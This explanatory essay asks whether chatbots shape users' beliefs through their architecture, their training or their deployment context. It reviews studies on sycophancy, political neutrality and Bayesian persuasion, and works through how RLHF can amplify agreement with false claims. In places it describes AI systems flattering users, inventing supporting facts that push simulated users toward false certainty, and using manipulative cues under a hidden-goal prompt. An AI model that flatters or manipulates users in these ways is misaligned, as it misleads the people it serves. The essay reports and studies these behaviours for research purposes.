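# Do language models shape users' beliefs because of their architecture, or because of training and context?

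## What the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, and a chatbot is a product that lets people converse with one. People consult chatbots about politics, health and money, and some come away with new beliefs. The dispute is over whether that influence comes from the way the models are built, the training developers give them, or the instructions and products they are used with.

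*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,088 people in the United States each chatted with one of six leading models. Most participants discussed policy proposals, one of which was that the government should pay every adult $1,000 a month. They rated their support from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation of about ten minutes. A participant might start at 4, ask the chatbot whether such payments discourage people from working, read a few paragraphs in reply, and finish at 6. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. The dispute is about whether such changes result from the model's architecture or from its training and context.

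The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether the reply changed her view at all, or whether ten minutes of thinking about cash grants would have done the same. Hewitt and colleagues included a control group, who talked to the chatbot about travel, so that they could subtract changes not caused by discussing the policy. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) specify more exactly that a belief depends on an AI system's output when the system's framing, synthesis or recommendation is a non-trivial causal factor in the person's adopting it. The person need not notice this influence. She may think she reached 6 on her own, even though the reply determined which considerations seemed important to her.

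The other question is why the reply read as it did, and this is the one in dispute. An argument about the source of influence needs evidence from tests of models and from studies of human readers. Tests without readers can explain why a reply takes one form rather than another, but they cannot show that anybody believed it. Studies of readers can show that beliefs changed, but they reveal little about what made the replies effective if they use a single model with a single set of instructions.

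### How a chatbot writes its reply

Language models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives an illustration: after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8 per cent to "participants", 6 per cent to "women", 5 per cent to "men", and ever smaller amounts to thousands of others. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. The basic quantity is therefore

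p(next token | all previous tokens)

where the bar means "given". The probability of a whole reply is a product of such terms:

p(reply | context) = p(token 1 | context) × p(token 2 | context, token 1) × p(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same question can produce different replies. Replies vary more when a setting called temperature is high, because the software then picks less likely tokens more often. The participant with the cash-grant question read only one of the many replies she could have received, so a claim about a chatbot's influence is about the whole range of possible replies.

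The architecture, the weights and the context together determine the probabilities. The architecture is the fixed design of the model and the parts around it, and it determines what sort of calculation turns earlier tokens into probabilities. The weights are the numbers used in that calculation, often many billions of them, and training sets their values. The context is everything to the right of the bar. Each rival view emphasizes one of these three.

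Training begins with random weights. In pretraining, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the objective as minimising the negative log-likelihood. The penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is about 2.5 if that probability was 8 per cent and about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If asked whether cash grants put people off work, it may well continue with more similar questions, as if completing a questionnaire.

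Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on example prompts paired with good responses. SFT uses the same arithmetic as pretraining but different text. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, according to Barolo. Later systems often use millions, some of them machine-written.

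In the next stage, preference optimisation, people compare several responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train the model to produce the kind of response people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights from the comparisons themselves. Both methods change which replies are likely while the model still generates them token by token, as before.

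A finished model still needs a product around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and other software. The most relevant parts of such a system here are the system prompt and memory. The system prompt is text that the company running the product places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. Memory consists of notes from earlier conversations that the product stores and inserts into later ones. Both become part of "all previous tokens", as does the conversation itself, without changing the weights. These tokens, the interface and the user's purpose make up the deployment context.

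Even a short prompt is context. The supplement to *DeliberationBench* gives the whole system prompt for the policy conversations, a single line telling the model not to disclose its name or maker. Participants also found an editable opening message already typed for them, which asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. A company can shape the context much more. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default that a business may switch off, for instance to provide one-sided material for debate practice. With that default off, the same weights could have given our participant arguments for only one side.

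The generative component of an AI system is the part that writes new text. In an ordinary chatbot, a single generative component works out an answer to the question about cash grants, chooses which evidence to include, and finds the words. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer produce that reasoning the same way. If the product searches the web, the pages it finds enter the context, but the generative component still writes the summary that the user reads.

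A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote, and the reader opens some of them, compares them and decides whom to trust. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes the move from search engines to language models as a shift from filtering to generation, in which searching, selecting and explaining are combined in one response. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) makes a similar contrast, and adds that ranked lists expose competing viewpoints and show where each came from. Search engines also steer readers by what they rank at the top, so the contrast is easy to overstate. But the pages still have different authors, who may disagree with one another where the reader can see it.

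### What counts as influence

Influence, in the broad sense, is any change, good or bad, that the system's output causes in a user's beliefs or choices. People use the word with at least four meanings, and much of the disagreement about chatbots comes from switching between them.

Informing is the least worrying kind of influence. If the participant moves from 4 to 6 because she learns how a real trial of cash grants turned out, most people would say the chatbot has helped her. Hewitt and colleagues make this point about complex policies, where people may change their views just because they understand the details better.

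Directional influence occurs when a system moves its users, on average, towards one position, such as the answer the model gives by default. A single conversation can't reveal it, because another user may move the opposite way. It matters because a system that talks with a very large number of people could make opinion more uniform in a way that one person giving the same advice could not. Anthropic gives this as a reason for Claude to be wary of promoting its own views. Directional influence doesn't require falsehood, since accurate information can also move most readers the same way, and on some questions it should.

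A user who already supports cash grants may support them more firmly after talking to a model. Studies that record only whether people switched sides will miss this change because, as *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out, a person can reach the same final decision with more or less confidence. Averages can also hide this reinforcement. If supporters become more supportive and opponents more opposed, the mean may stay the same even though nearly everyone's view has changed. An obvious possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or give way to the user more than the evidence warrants.

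The term "manipulation" describes how a person is influenced. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they withstand the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a machine, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses whether such terms apply at all when no human intention explains the influence. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by counting manipulative cues in the model's text and measuring changes in belief separately. This seems sensible, because one can recognise a false appeal to urgency without deciding whether the program that wrote it has intentions.

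These senses overlap, since a single reply may inform one reader, strengthen another's existing belief, and shift the average belief among readers. But evidence that models shape beliefs in one sense is not evidence that they do so in the others.

### What "unavoidable" could mean

The claim that a chatbot's influence is unavoidable may mean only that, whatever its training and prompt, some users will end up believing something they otherwise would not have. This is very hard to deny. It is also true of encyclopaedias and railway timetables, and a chatbot that never changed any user's beliefs would be of no use.

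A stronger claim is that the architecture fixes the direction of the effect, so that systems built on it push users towards the same side however developers train and prompt them. Two systems with the same architecture that pushed users in opposite directions would refute this. The strongest claim is that the architecture fixes the size of the effect, and one system with the same architecture but a clearly smaller effect would refute that. A weaker version is that the effect can vary in size but cannot fall below some minimum, which its proponents need to specify.

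In the cash-grant case, the claims are that the participant's rating would change, that it would rise, and that it would rise by about two points. Establishing that it would change does not establish the direction or size of the change.

The architecture view, one of three in this dispute, holds that language models influence users' beliefs because a single generative component selects, frames and words everything the user reads. On this view, training and prompts can change the form of the influence but cannot remove it.

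According to the training view, the opinions a model expresses and the way it deals with people come from the texts and ratings used to train it, not from next-token generation, which by itself favours no opinion or manner. The same architecture, trained differently, would therefore shift users' beliefs in a different direction, or shift them less.

On the context view, the same trained model can inform users, flatter them or campaign for a cause, depending on its system prompt, its memory, the interface and the user's purpose. Responsibility for the influence then falls largely on whoever sets up these conditions.

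### Telling the causes apart

To learn what one factor contributes, an experimenter varies it and holds the other two fixed. Training is fairly easy to vary because developers of open models often publish both the base model and the assistant they made from it. The two share an architecture, and a researcher can give both the same prompts. Context is even easier to vary. Akbulut and colleagues used one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and changed the system prompt. In one condition, the prompt included a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. In another, it included the hidden goal without the cues and prohibited deception. Architecture is harder to vary on its own. A researcher might replace a single model with a system in which a separate part picks the evidence, but the new part usually has its own training and instructions, so all three factors change together.

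*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports experiments that keep a question and a wrong answer fixed and vary only whether the user, a neutral third party or an apparently credible source endorses the answer. If a model moves towards the wrong answer no matter who endorses it, agreeableness towards the user cannot be the whole explanation.

All such comparisons need a stated alternative. No chatbot without training or context exists to serve as a baseline, because a network with random weights produces gibberish and the user's question is already context. "The effect of training" can only mean the effect of this training compared with some other training. Epidemiologists have faced a related difficulty in arguing for decades over what share of a disease to attribute to smoking or to genes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* uses a distinction from the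 epidemiologists Greenland and Robins between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part even if the disease would have occurred anyway. If the chatbot persuaded a participant who would otherwise have reached 6 the following week by reading a newspaper, she counts only as an etiologic case.

When architecture, training and context interact, there is no unique way to divide their influence into percentages. In an invented example, a chatbot with ordinary training and a neutral prompt moves readers by 1 point on a scale of 100. Training that favours persuasive writing raises this to 2, a system prompt that tells the model to persuade raises it to 3, and the two together raise it to 10. Removing the special training from the combination lowers the effect by 7, and removing the prompt instead lowers it by 8. These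 losses add up to 15, although the whole rise above the starting point was only 9. Adding the factors one after the other gives shares that do sum to 9, but the shares depend on the order. Training accounts for 1 point if it is added first and 7 if it is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives 4 points for training and 5 for the prompt, but this is a bookkeeping convention that the experimental results don't justify.

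Medical statistics has the same problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions attributed to several exposures may sum to more than 100 per cent, and proposes a method whose weights sum to exactly 100. The method assigns weights to classes of "causal pies", each a set of causes that together suffice for the disease, so a combination of causes can have its own share. In the invented example, a similar accounting would attribute 1 point of the rise to the training alone, 2 to the prompt alone, and the remaining 6 to the two acting together, and no further measurement would divide those 6 points between them.

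## The case that a single generative component makes influence unavoidable

The architecture view traces a chatbot's influence to the single component that writes its replies. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place, but several works defend parts of it, and a reconstruction from those parts has four premises:

1. A single generative component writes everything the user reads in reply.
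2. Any reply must include some considerations and omit others, put them in some order, and frame them in some way.
3. Readers change their beliefs in response to what they read.
4. No independent part of the system holds a neutral standard against which to correct the reply.

Therefore a chatbot will influence its users, whatever its training and prompt.

If every reply involves selecting what to say, and readers respond to what they read, it nearly follows that replies have some influence. The premises that a single component generates the reply and that no independent standard exists to check it against rule out two ways the slant might have been reduced. Several authors' slants might have offset one another, and an independent checker might have removed whatever slant was left.

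A neutral standard could be missing either because a language model has no part that could apply an existing one, or because no such standard exists for any human or machine to apply.

### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that generative systems have no internal means of verifying claims or maintaining beliefs. They use the word *Epistemia* for a structural condition in which plausible wording replaces checking whether a claim is justified, so that the user has an answer without having done the work of judging it. They call it "an architectural phenomenon" that arises whenever people rely on such systems for knowledge.

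To make their case, they divide human judgment into seven stages, compare each with a corresponding stage in a language model, and call the differences "fault lines".

| Fault line | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | starts from perception and social experience | starts from text |
| Parsing | takes in a situation | splits a string into tokens |
| Experience | draws on memories and learned concepts | draws on statistical associations |
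| Motivation | has emotions and goals | has no aims of its own |
| Causality | reasons about causes | relies on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | notices uncertainty and can withhold judgment | must always produce an output |
| Value | judges with something at stake | predicts tokens with nothing at stake |

The fault line in metacognition is the most relevant to the model's lack of a standard for truth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe generation as a random walk through a network of possible tokens, in which the model separates likely continuations from unlikely ones but not true from false. On their account, a conclusion is where the walk stops, and the system cannot test a claim and withdraw it at any step.

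This argument infers too much about a network's internal computation from the form of its output. A network that outputs only probabilities may still compute whether a statement fits the evidence as it produces them, depending on what it learned in training. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026), a reply to the paper, adds that the picture of a walk is too crude, because each probability depends on the whole context as it develops, not on fixed links between words.

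Models can also withhold judgment, since a refusal leaves the reader's question open even though it consists of generated tokens like any other reply. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a late 2025 test of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Google's Gemini refused to answer no matter how often the testers asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which regularly answered.

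Even if all seven fault lines are real, Epistemia describes how people come to hold a belief and does little to predict which belief they end up with. Quattrociocchi and colleagues insist that it persists even when the answers are accurate. A user who accepts a fair summary of the cash-grant trials without scrutiny is in the same condition as one who accepts a slanted summary. The concept therefore gives no reason to expect users' beliefs to shift in a particular direction or by a particular amount.

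The paper by Quattrociocchi and colleagues does support the premise that readers respond to a chatbot's language. People treat fluent and confident language as a sign of accuracy, and the paper cites a mock-trial study in which jurors found more confident witnesses more credible. If a chatbot writes fluently whether or not it is right, its readers may believe it more than they should. The paper is theoretical, so measuring how much more would require experiments with readers.

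### Whether a neutral reply is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) draw on political philosophy to argue that there is no neutral standard, because every reply favours some political viewpoints over others. Moderation is itself a political position, so a chatbot that recommends a smaller cash grant as a compromise sides against both the people who want the full sum and those who want nothing. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality endorses particular values, such as tolerance and civility.

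No one could confirm that a reply was neutral, whether neutrality means having neutral effects or neutral intentions. The effects are too uncertain to measure in full, and no outsider can be sure of the intentions.

These arguments support the second and fourth premises, but they do not depend on a generative component, since they apply equally to a newspaper column or a civics lesson. When Fisher and colleagues discuss AI in particular, they mostly point to training, where both the text and the people whose ratings shape the model are biased. Brookings also says that developers cannot entirely eliminate political bias because of how they train the models. The only reason Fisher and colleagues give that concerns generation itself is randomness. A model that was neutral on average could still give a one-sided reply on a particular occasion. But these random slants have no overall direction,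 so a user who asked often enough would see slants toward both sides.

Even if a model can never be exactly neutral, it may still come close, just as a carpenter who can't cut a plank to exactly one metre can get within a millimetre. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways of approximating it. In a single reply, a system can refuse, avoid the question by offering related facts, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its own bias. Across many replies, it can treat all users alike, mirror each user's outlook, or publish a description of its leanings. The eighth way is to let people choose among many chatbots with different slants.

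Presenting all reasonable viewpoints requires somebody to decide which ones are reasonable, and it may make weak positions seem more credible than they are. Mirroring the user's views seems to respect their autonomy but may entrench what they already believe.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how close some models came, using political opinion questions in many different wordings. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 per cent of its answers. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it in about 21 per cent, and Llama 3.3 in about 8 per cent. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and a check by two people on a small sample found only 75 per cent agreement. Newer models have since replaced all three. Still, each of these models writes its answers with a single generative component, so the differences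 between them are hard to reconcile with the idea that this design fixes how one-sided a reply must be.

Fisher and colleagues mention a way to resist the claim that neutrality is impossible. Someone who accepts tolerance as a starting point can ask only that the *justification* of a political principle not assume that one conception of the good life is superior. That sort of neutrality may be achievable, though a person who rejects the starting point will not call it neutral.

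### What a rational reader can expect

The premise that readers respond to what they read admits a more exact test. Consider a Bayesian reader, meaning one who revises her beliefs according to the rules of probability. Let h be a hypothesis and m a reply she might receive. P(h) is her belief before reading, P(h | m) is her belief after reading m, and P(m) is the probability she gives to receiving m. Multiplying the last two gives her probability that h is true *and* she receives m. Adding this up over every possible reply gives back her probability that h is true:

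Σₘ P(m) P(h | m) = P(h)

So she expects her belief after reading to equal, on average, her belief before. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, state this in economists' terms. They say that a Bayesian's beliefs are a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value is its present value. Writers on AI safety call this "conservation of expected evidence". The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that the balance depends on the size of the possible changes as well as their direction, so a likely small change one way offsets an unlikely large change the other way.

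Suppose the participant gives a 40 per cent chance to the hypothesis that cash grants noticeably reduce work. The chatbot will open with one of two trials. In the discouraging trial recipients worked less, and in the reassuring one they worked as much as before. She thinks the discouraging trial will come first with probability 0.7 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Her probability of reading about it first is therefore

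0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

If that happens, her belief rises to 0.28 / 0.40, or 70 per cent. If the reassuring trial comes first, which has probability 0.60, her belief falls to 0.12 / 0.60, or 20 per cent. The average is

0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.40

which is where she started.

Either reply changes her mind considerably, so for this reader some influence is unavoidable. A reply would leave her belief unchanged only if she considered it equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. But she has no reason to expect the conversation to make her more worried about cash grants, or less. The example therefore supports the architecture view's weakest claim, that influence exists, but not any claim about the direction of that influence.

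### How beliefs come to drift one way

Her expectation depends on her own uncertainty about the hypothesis, but grants either reduce work or they do not. If they do not, she will read about the discouraging trial first only 20 per cent of the time, and her average belief will be 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.20, or 30 per cent. If they do, the same calculation gives 55 per cent. Honest replies would therefore have a directional influence on a large group of readers like her, moving their average belief towards the truth.

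Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that, in general, if a reader correctly judges how likely each signal is under each hypothesis, her average belief in the truth cannot fall, and it rises if the signal is at all informative. An individual reader's belief in the truth can still fall. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a die is loaded so that a five comes up one time in five. If it is loaded, one throw will show another number 80 per cent of the time, and her belief will drop to about 9.6 per cent. But a five raises her belief by enough that the average still rises, to 10.064 per cent.

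This affects how companies and critics view the same chatbot. Kartik and colleagues show that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects informative evidence to move the other, on average, closer to their own view. An engineer who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that grants reduce work would expect the participant's belief to fall from 40 per cent to 32.5 per cent. A critic who is nearly sure that grants do reduce work would expect it to rise. Both could sincerely predict that an unbiased chatbot will lead users to agree with them more.

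The more troubling cause of drift is selection that the reader doesn't correct for. Suppose the chatbot opens with the discouraging trial half the time regardless of the truth, and otherwise behaves as she assumes. This raises the chance that she reads about that trial first from 40 to 70 per cent. If she doesn't know about the slant, she still raises her belief to 70 per cent whenever she reads about that trial first, and her average belief rises to 55 per cent. If she knows exactly how the slant works, reading about it first raises her belief only to about 49 per cent, and her average belief returns to 40 per cent.

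An equally strong and equally hidden slant towards the reassuring trial would bring the average down to 30 per cent. One component writes the entire reply in both cases. The direction of the influence depends on which trial the slant favours, which the four premises don't cover.

Real readers seem to make far too little allowance for how the information they see was selected. Enke, in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and took the average of what they saw as the average of everything. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of this selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes. Both experiments make it more plausible that a slant in a model's replies would carry over into its users' beliefs, though neither was about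 chatbots.

Choices can shift in one direction even when average belief does not change. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a judge who thinks a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of being guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. It therefore incriminates 60 per cent of defendants, half of whom are guilty, and the judge convicts them all. An investigation that always revealed the truth would have led to convictions in only 30 per cent of cases. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and her average belief is still 30 per cent.

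So the averaging result offers less protection than it first appears. But the prosecutor chose the investigation to secure convictions. A chatbot would similarly need training or instructions that favoured a particular choice by users, and having a single author does not provide that.

### Replies that follow the user's opinion

The architecture might still slant a model's answers in a direction that varies from user to user. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, argues that a model that generates a likely continuation of the user's words will also tend to continue the user's assumptions. If a person asks why a theory is definitely true, the model becomes more likely to generate text that treats it as true. As the conversation goes on, the chatbot's own earlier replies strengthen this tendency.

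This comes closest to explaining slanted replies by generation alone, although Du does not present it that way. Du also attributes the bias to training data, fine-tuning for helpfulness and the user interface, and says that it is not guaranteed to appear. The article discusses possible mechanisms but does not measure any of them.

It is also appropriate for a model's answer to depend partly on the user's words. If a user mentions that she runs a shop in a town where a cash-grant trial took place, a good answer should change. *BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy by subtracting the change a rational reasoner would make in response to the same information. By that standard, only the remaining change is bias, and *BASIL* reports that further fine-tuning significantly reduced it. Whether base models already show this bias is an empirical question.

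Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model how a chatbot that follows the user would affect a Bayesian who was unaware of it. The user states a hypothesis, choosing each one with a probability equal to her belief in it, and the chatbot produces evidence as though that hypothesis were true. Among 100 people who share the participant's beliefs, about 40 tell the chatbot that grants reduce work, and 60 say that they do not. Each then receives matching evidence, so 40 of the 100 should read about the discouraging trial first, the same share they expected from an honest source. The group's average belief that grants reduce work therefore stays at 40 per cent.

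But if each person keeps asking about the same opinion, the 40 grow steadily more certain that grants reduce work and the 60 more certain that they do not, even though nobody has learned anything about grants. This is purely reinforcement, with no directional influence.

Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, and the first example was 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from GPT-5.1. A natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. An example like 8-10-12 fits that guess but doesn't show that it is too narrow.

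When the model had no instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When it had to use a fixed list of random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people dropped out before giving a final rating in the random condition, and a number puzzle doesn't involve people's loyalties as a political question does. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that true but selectively chosen examples can keep people from a correct answer. It also counts against any claim that the effect has a fixed size, because the same model wrote the messages in both conditions and only the system prompt differed.

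Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user expresses an opinion, and a chatbot with two relevant facts available mentions one. A sycophantic chatbot reports, or invents, whichever fact best supports the opinion. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became 99 per cent certain of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered this rate, as did warning users that it might flatter them, but even with both measures the rate stayed higher than with an impartial chatbot unless sycophancy was rare.

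The impartial chatbot in these simulations picks one of its two facts at random. It also writes everything the user reads and leaves something out of every reply, but it almost never produces a confident false belief. At least among ideal reasoners, the rule a chatbot uses to select facts matters far more than the need to select them.

### Textbooks, editors and advisers

An obvious objection is that the premises apply to much besides chatbots. A textbook author selects, arranges and words the material, and students believe much of it. Enke observes that limited space, time and attention force news outlets to select what they report, and that they often do so according to what their audience already believes. If Fisher and colleagues are right, editors have no neutral standard for making that selection either. Chandra and colleagues compare the sycophantic chatbot with the "yes-men" who surround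 powerful people.

If the argument proves that influence is unavoidable, it proves this for nearly all communication. A defender of the architecture view may agree but say that chatbots differ in two ways that make unavoidable influence more serious.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues stress that a chatbot merges many sources into a single voice, so readers see any disagreement among them only if the chatbot reports it. This is a good reason to think that readers will find it harder to allow for how the chatbot selected its material, and the example of the two trials shows how much that can matter. But encyclopaedias merge sources too, and a chatbot can report disagreement, as GPT-4o did in nearly all its answers to Fisher and colleagues' opinion questions.

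The other difference is scale. If 1,000 human advisers each push their clients by five points, in one of two directions at random, the pushes largely cancel and the average across all clients will typically be within a fraction of a point of zero. If the same clients all consult one chatbot with a slant of five points, the average moves by the full five. Switching between chatbots helps only if their slants differ, and Fisher and colleagues noted in 2025 that most models at the time leaned liberal.

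Scale also means that rare harms can affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people. These are strong reasons to care about a slant once a model has one, but they do not explain why it would have one. Replies with no systematic slant would not push users in any consistent direction, even if a billion people read them.

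### The institutions on the human side

Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about Epistemia but argue that it rests on an unfair comparison. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a bare model, without the prompts, search tools, interface, users and organisations that surround it in practice. Cabitza and Colombo attribute part of the gap between the two to this choice.

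People are not especially reliable judges on their own. They mistake correlations for causes, are overconfident, and fail to suspend judgment when they should. Much of what makes human knowledge trustworthy is outside any individual, in written records, replication, hostile reviewers and procedures for catching mistakes. Cabitza and Colombo point out that a telescope does not perceive as an astronomer does, but astronomers get dependable results from telescopes because of the practices they have built around them. They argue that we should assess the whole practice of using a model, from the prompt to the person accountable for the consequences, and not the model alone.

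They illustrate this with a clinician who uses the same model in two ways. In the first, she asks a general-purpose chatbot and reads its answer. In the second, the system retrieves passages from an accredited clinical guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and marks any conflict between sources. She must check and countersign each claim before it enters a patient's record. The example is imaginary, but it gives reason to doubt two of the four premises. The generative component no longer writes everything she reads, since the guideline has its own authors, and she can correct the summary against an independent standard. The guideline can serve this purpose even if it isn't neutral, as long as it can contradict the model's output.

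Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipated such additions and regard them as partial mitigations. They say that document retrieval and other tools may reduce errors but cannot give a model beliefs or make it accountable. They add that these tools may make its answers more persuasive while leaving it unclear who is responsible. Cabitza and Colombo reply that this counts against the additions only if the standard has to be inside the model. A clinician who sees that the summary gives a different dose from the guideline can reject the summary, whether or not the model has beliefs about the dose.

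## The case that training puts the influence there

The training view predicts that two models of the same design will influence people differently if their training differs.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested part of this directly. They trained two copies of the same model on the same questions and candidate answers. The copies differed only in the simulated audience that chose between the answers. One audience was 90 per cent Democrats and the other 90 per cent Republicans, with choices based on American opinion surveys. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The two copies chose different answers to 40.9 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, five for each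 model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average.

Some of the disagreement may be chance, because training has random elements and nobody trained two copies on the same feedback. But chance alone would be unlikely to produce the expected direction 15 times out of 15. The effect also depended on how the feedback was used. Gentler training reduced the disagreement to 3.1 per cent for Qwen and 3.8 per cent for Mistral. In a single set of runs with a smaller Qwen model, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population reduced the disagreement from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent.

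This is strong evidence that architecture doesn't fix the direction of a model's opinions. It is weaker evidence about influence, because the models were answering multiple-choice questions and no users read their answers.

### How ratings turn into agreement

Preference optimisation can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. Raters sometimes choose a response because it agrees with the user, so the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and optimisation then makes agreeing replies more common.

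In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from three companies. That finding alone could not show whether training or architecture was responsible, because all five assistants generated text in the same way and had all been trained on human feedback. So the researchers examined the feedback. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response the rater chose. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

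Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a convincing reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human raters without internet access also chose the endorsement in some cases, more often when the misconception was harder to spot. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts to make it as appealing as possible.

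The results for the third step were mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When the researchers instead sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, two forms of sycophancy decreased.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation should have one effect or the other. Suppose the participant from the cash-grant study tells the chatbot that everyone in a certain trial stopped working, which is false. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with her and 0 if it corrects her, let r be the reply's reward, and let β be the strength of optimisation. In the ideal case, RLHF gives each reply a new probability proportional to

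old probability × e^(βr)

It follows that

change in the probability of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the old model's replies and Z is the average of e^(βr) across those replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(βr) than corrections. When optimisation is weak, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two groups.

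A small example shows how the steps fit together. Reward models commonly assume that the difference between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses one reply over the other. If raters choose agreement over correction 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the difference in reward is about 0.41. Suppose that all agreeing replies have one reward and all corrections another. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 raised to the power β. If the old model agreed with the false claim 30 per cent of the time, the new model would agree this often:

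| Strength of optimisation (β) | If raters choose agreement 60% of the time | If raters choose correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

The architecture and the starting model are the same in both columns. Under strong optimisation, a modest difference in the raters' preferences determines whether the model usually endorses the false claim or almost always corrects it. The starting model matters too. If it had agreed 1 per cent of the time, strong optimisation with the agreeable raters would have raised this to only 7 per cent.

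Rewards usually vary within each group, so training can favour the group with the lower average reward. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 90 per cent of agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and the other 10 per cent have a reward of 5. Corrections have the higher average reward, and weak optimisation (β = 0.1) slightly reduces agreement, from 30 to 29 per cent. But under stronger optimisation (β = 1), agreement rises to 71 per cent because the few highly rewarded replies become much more common.

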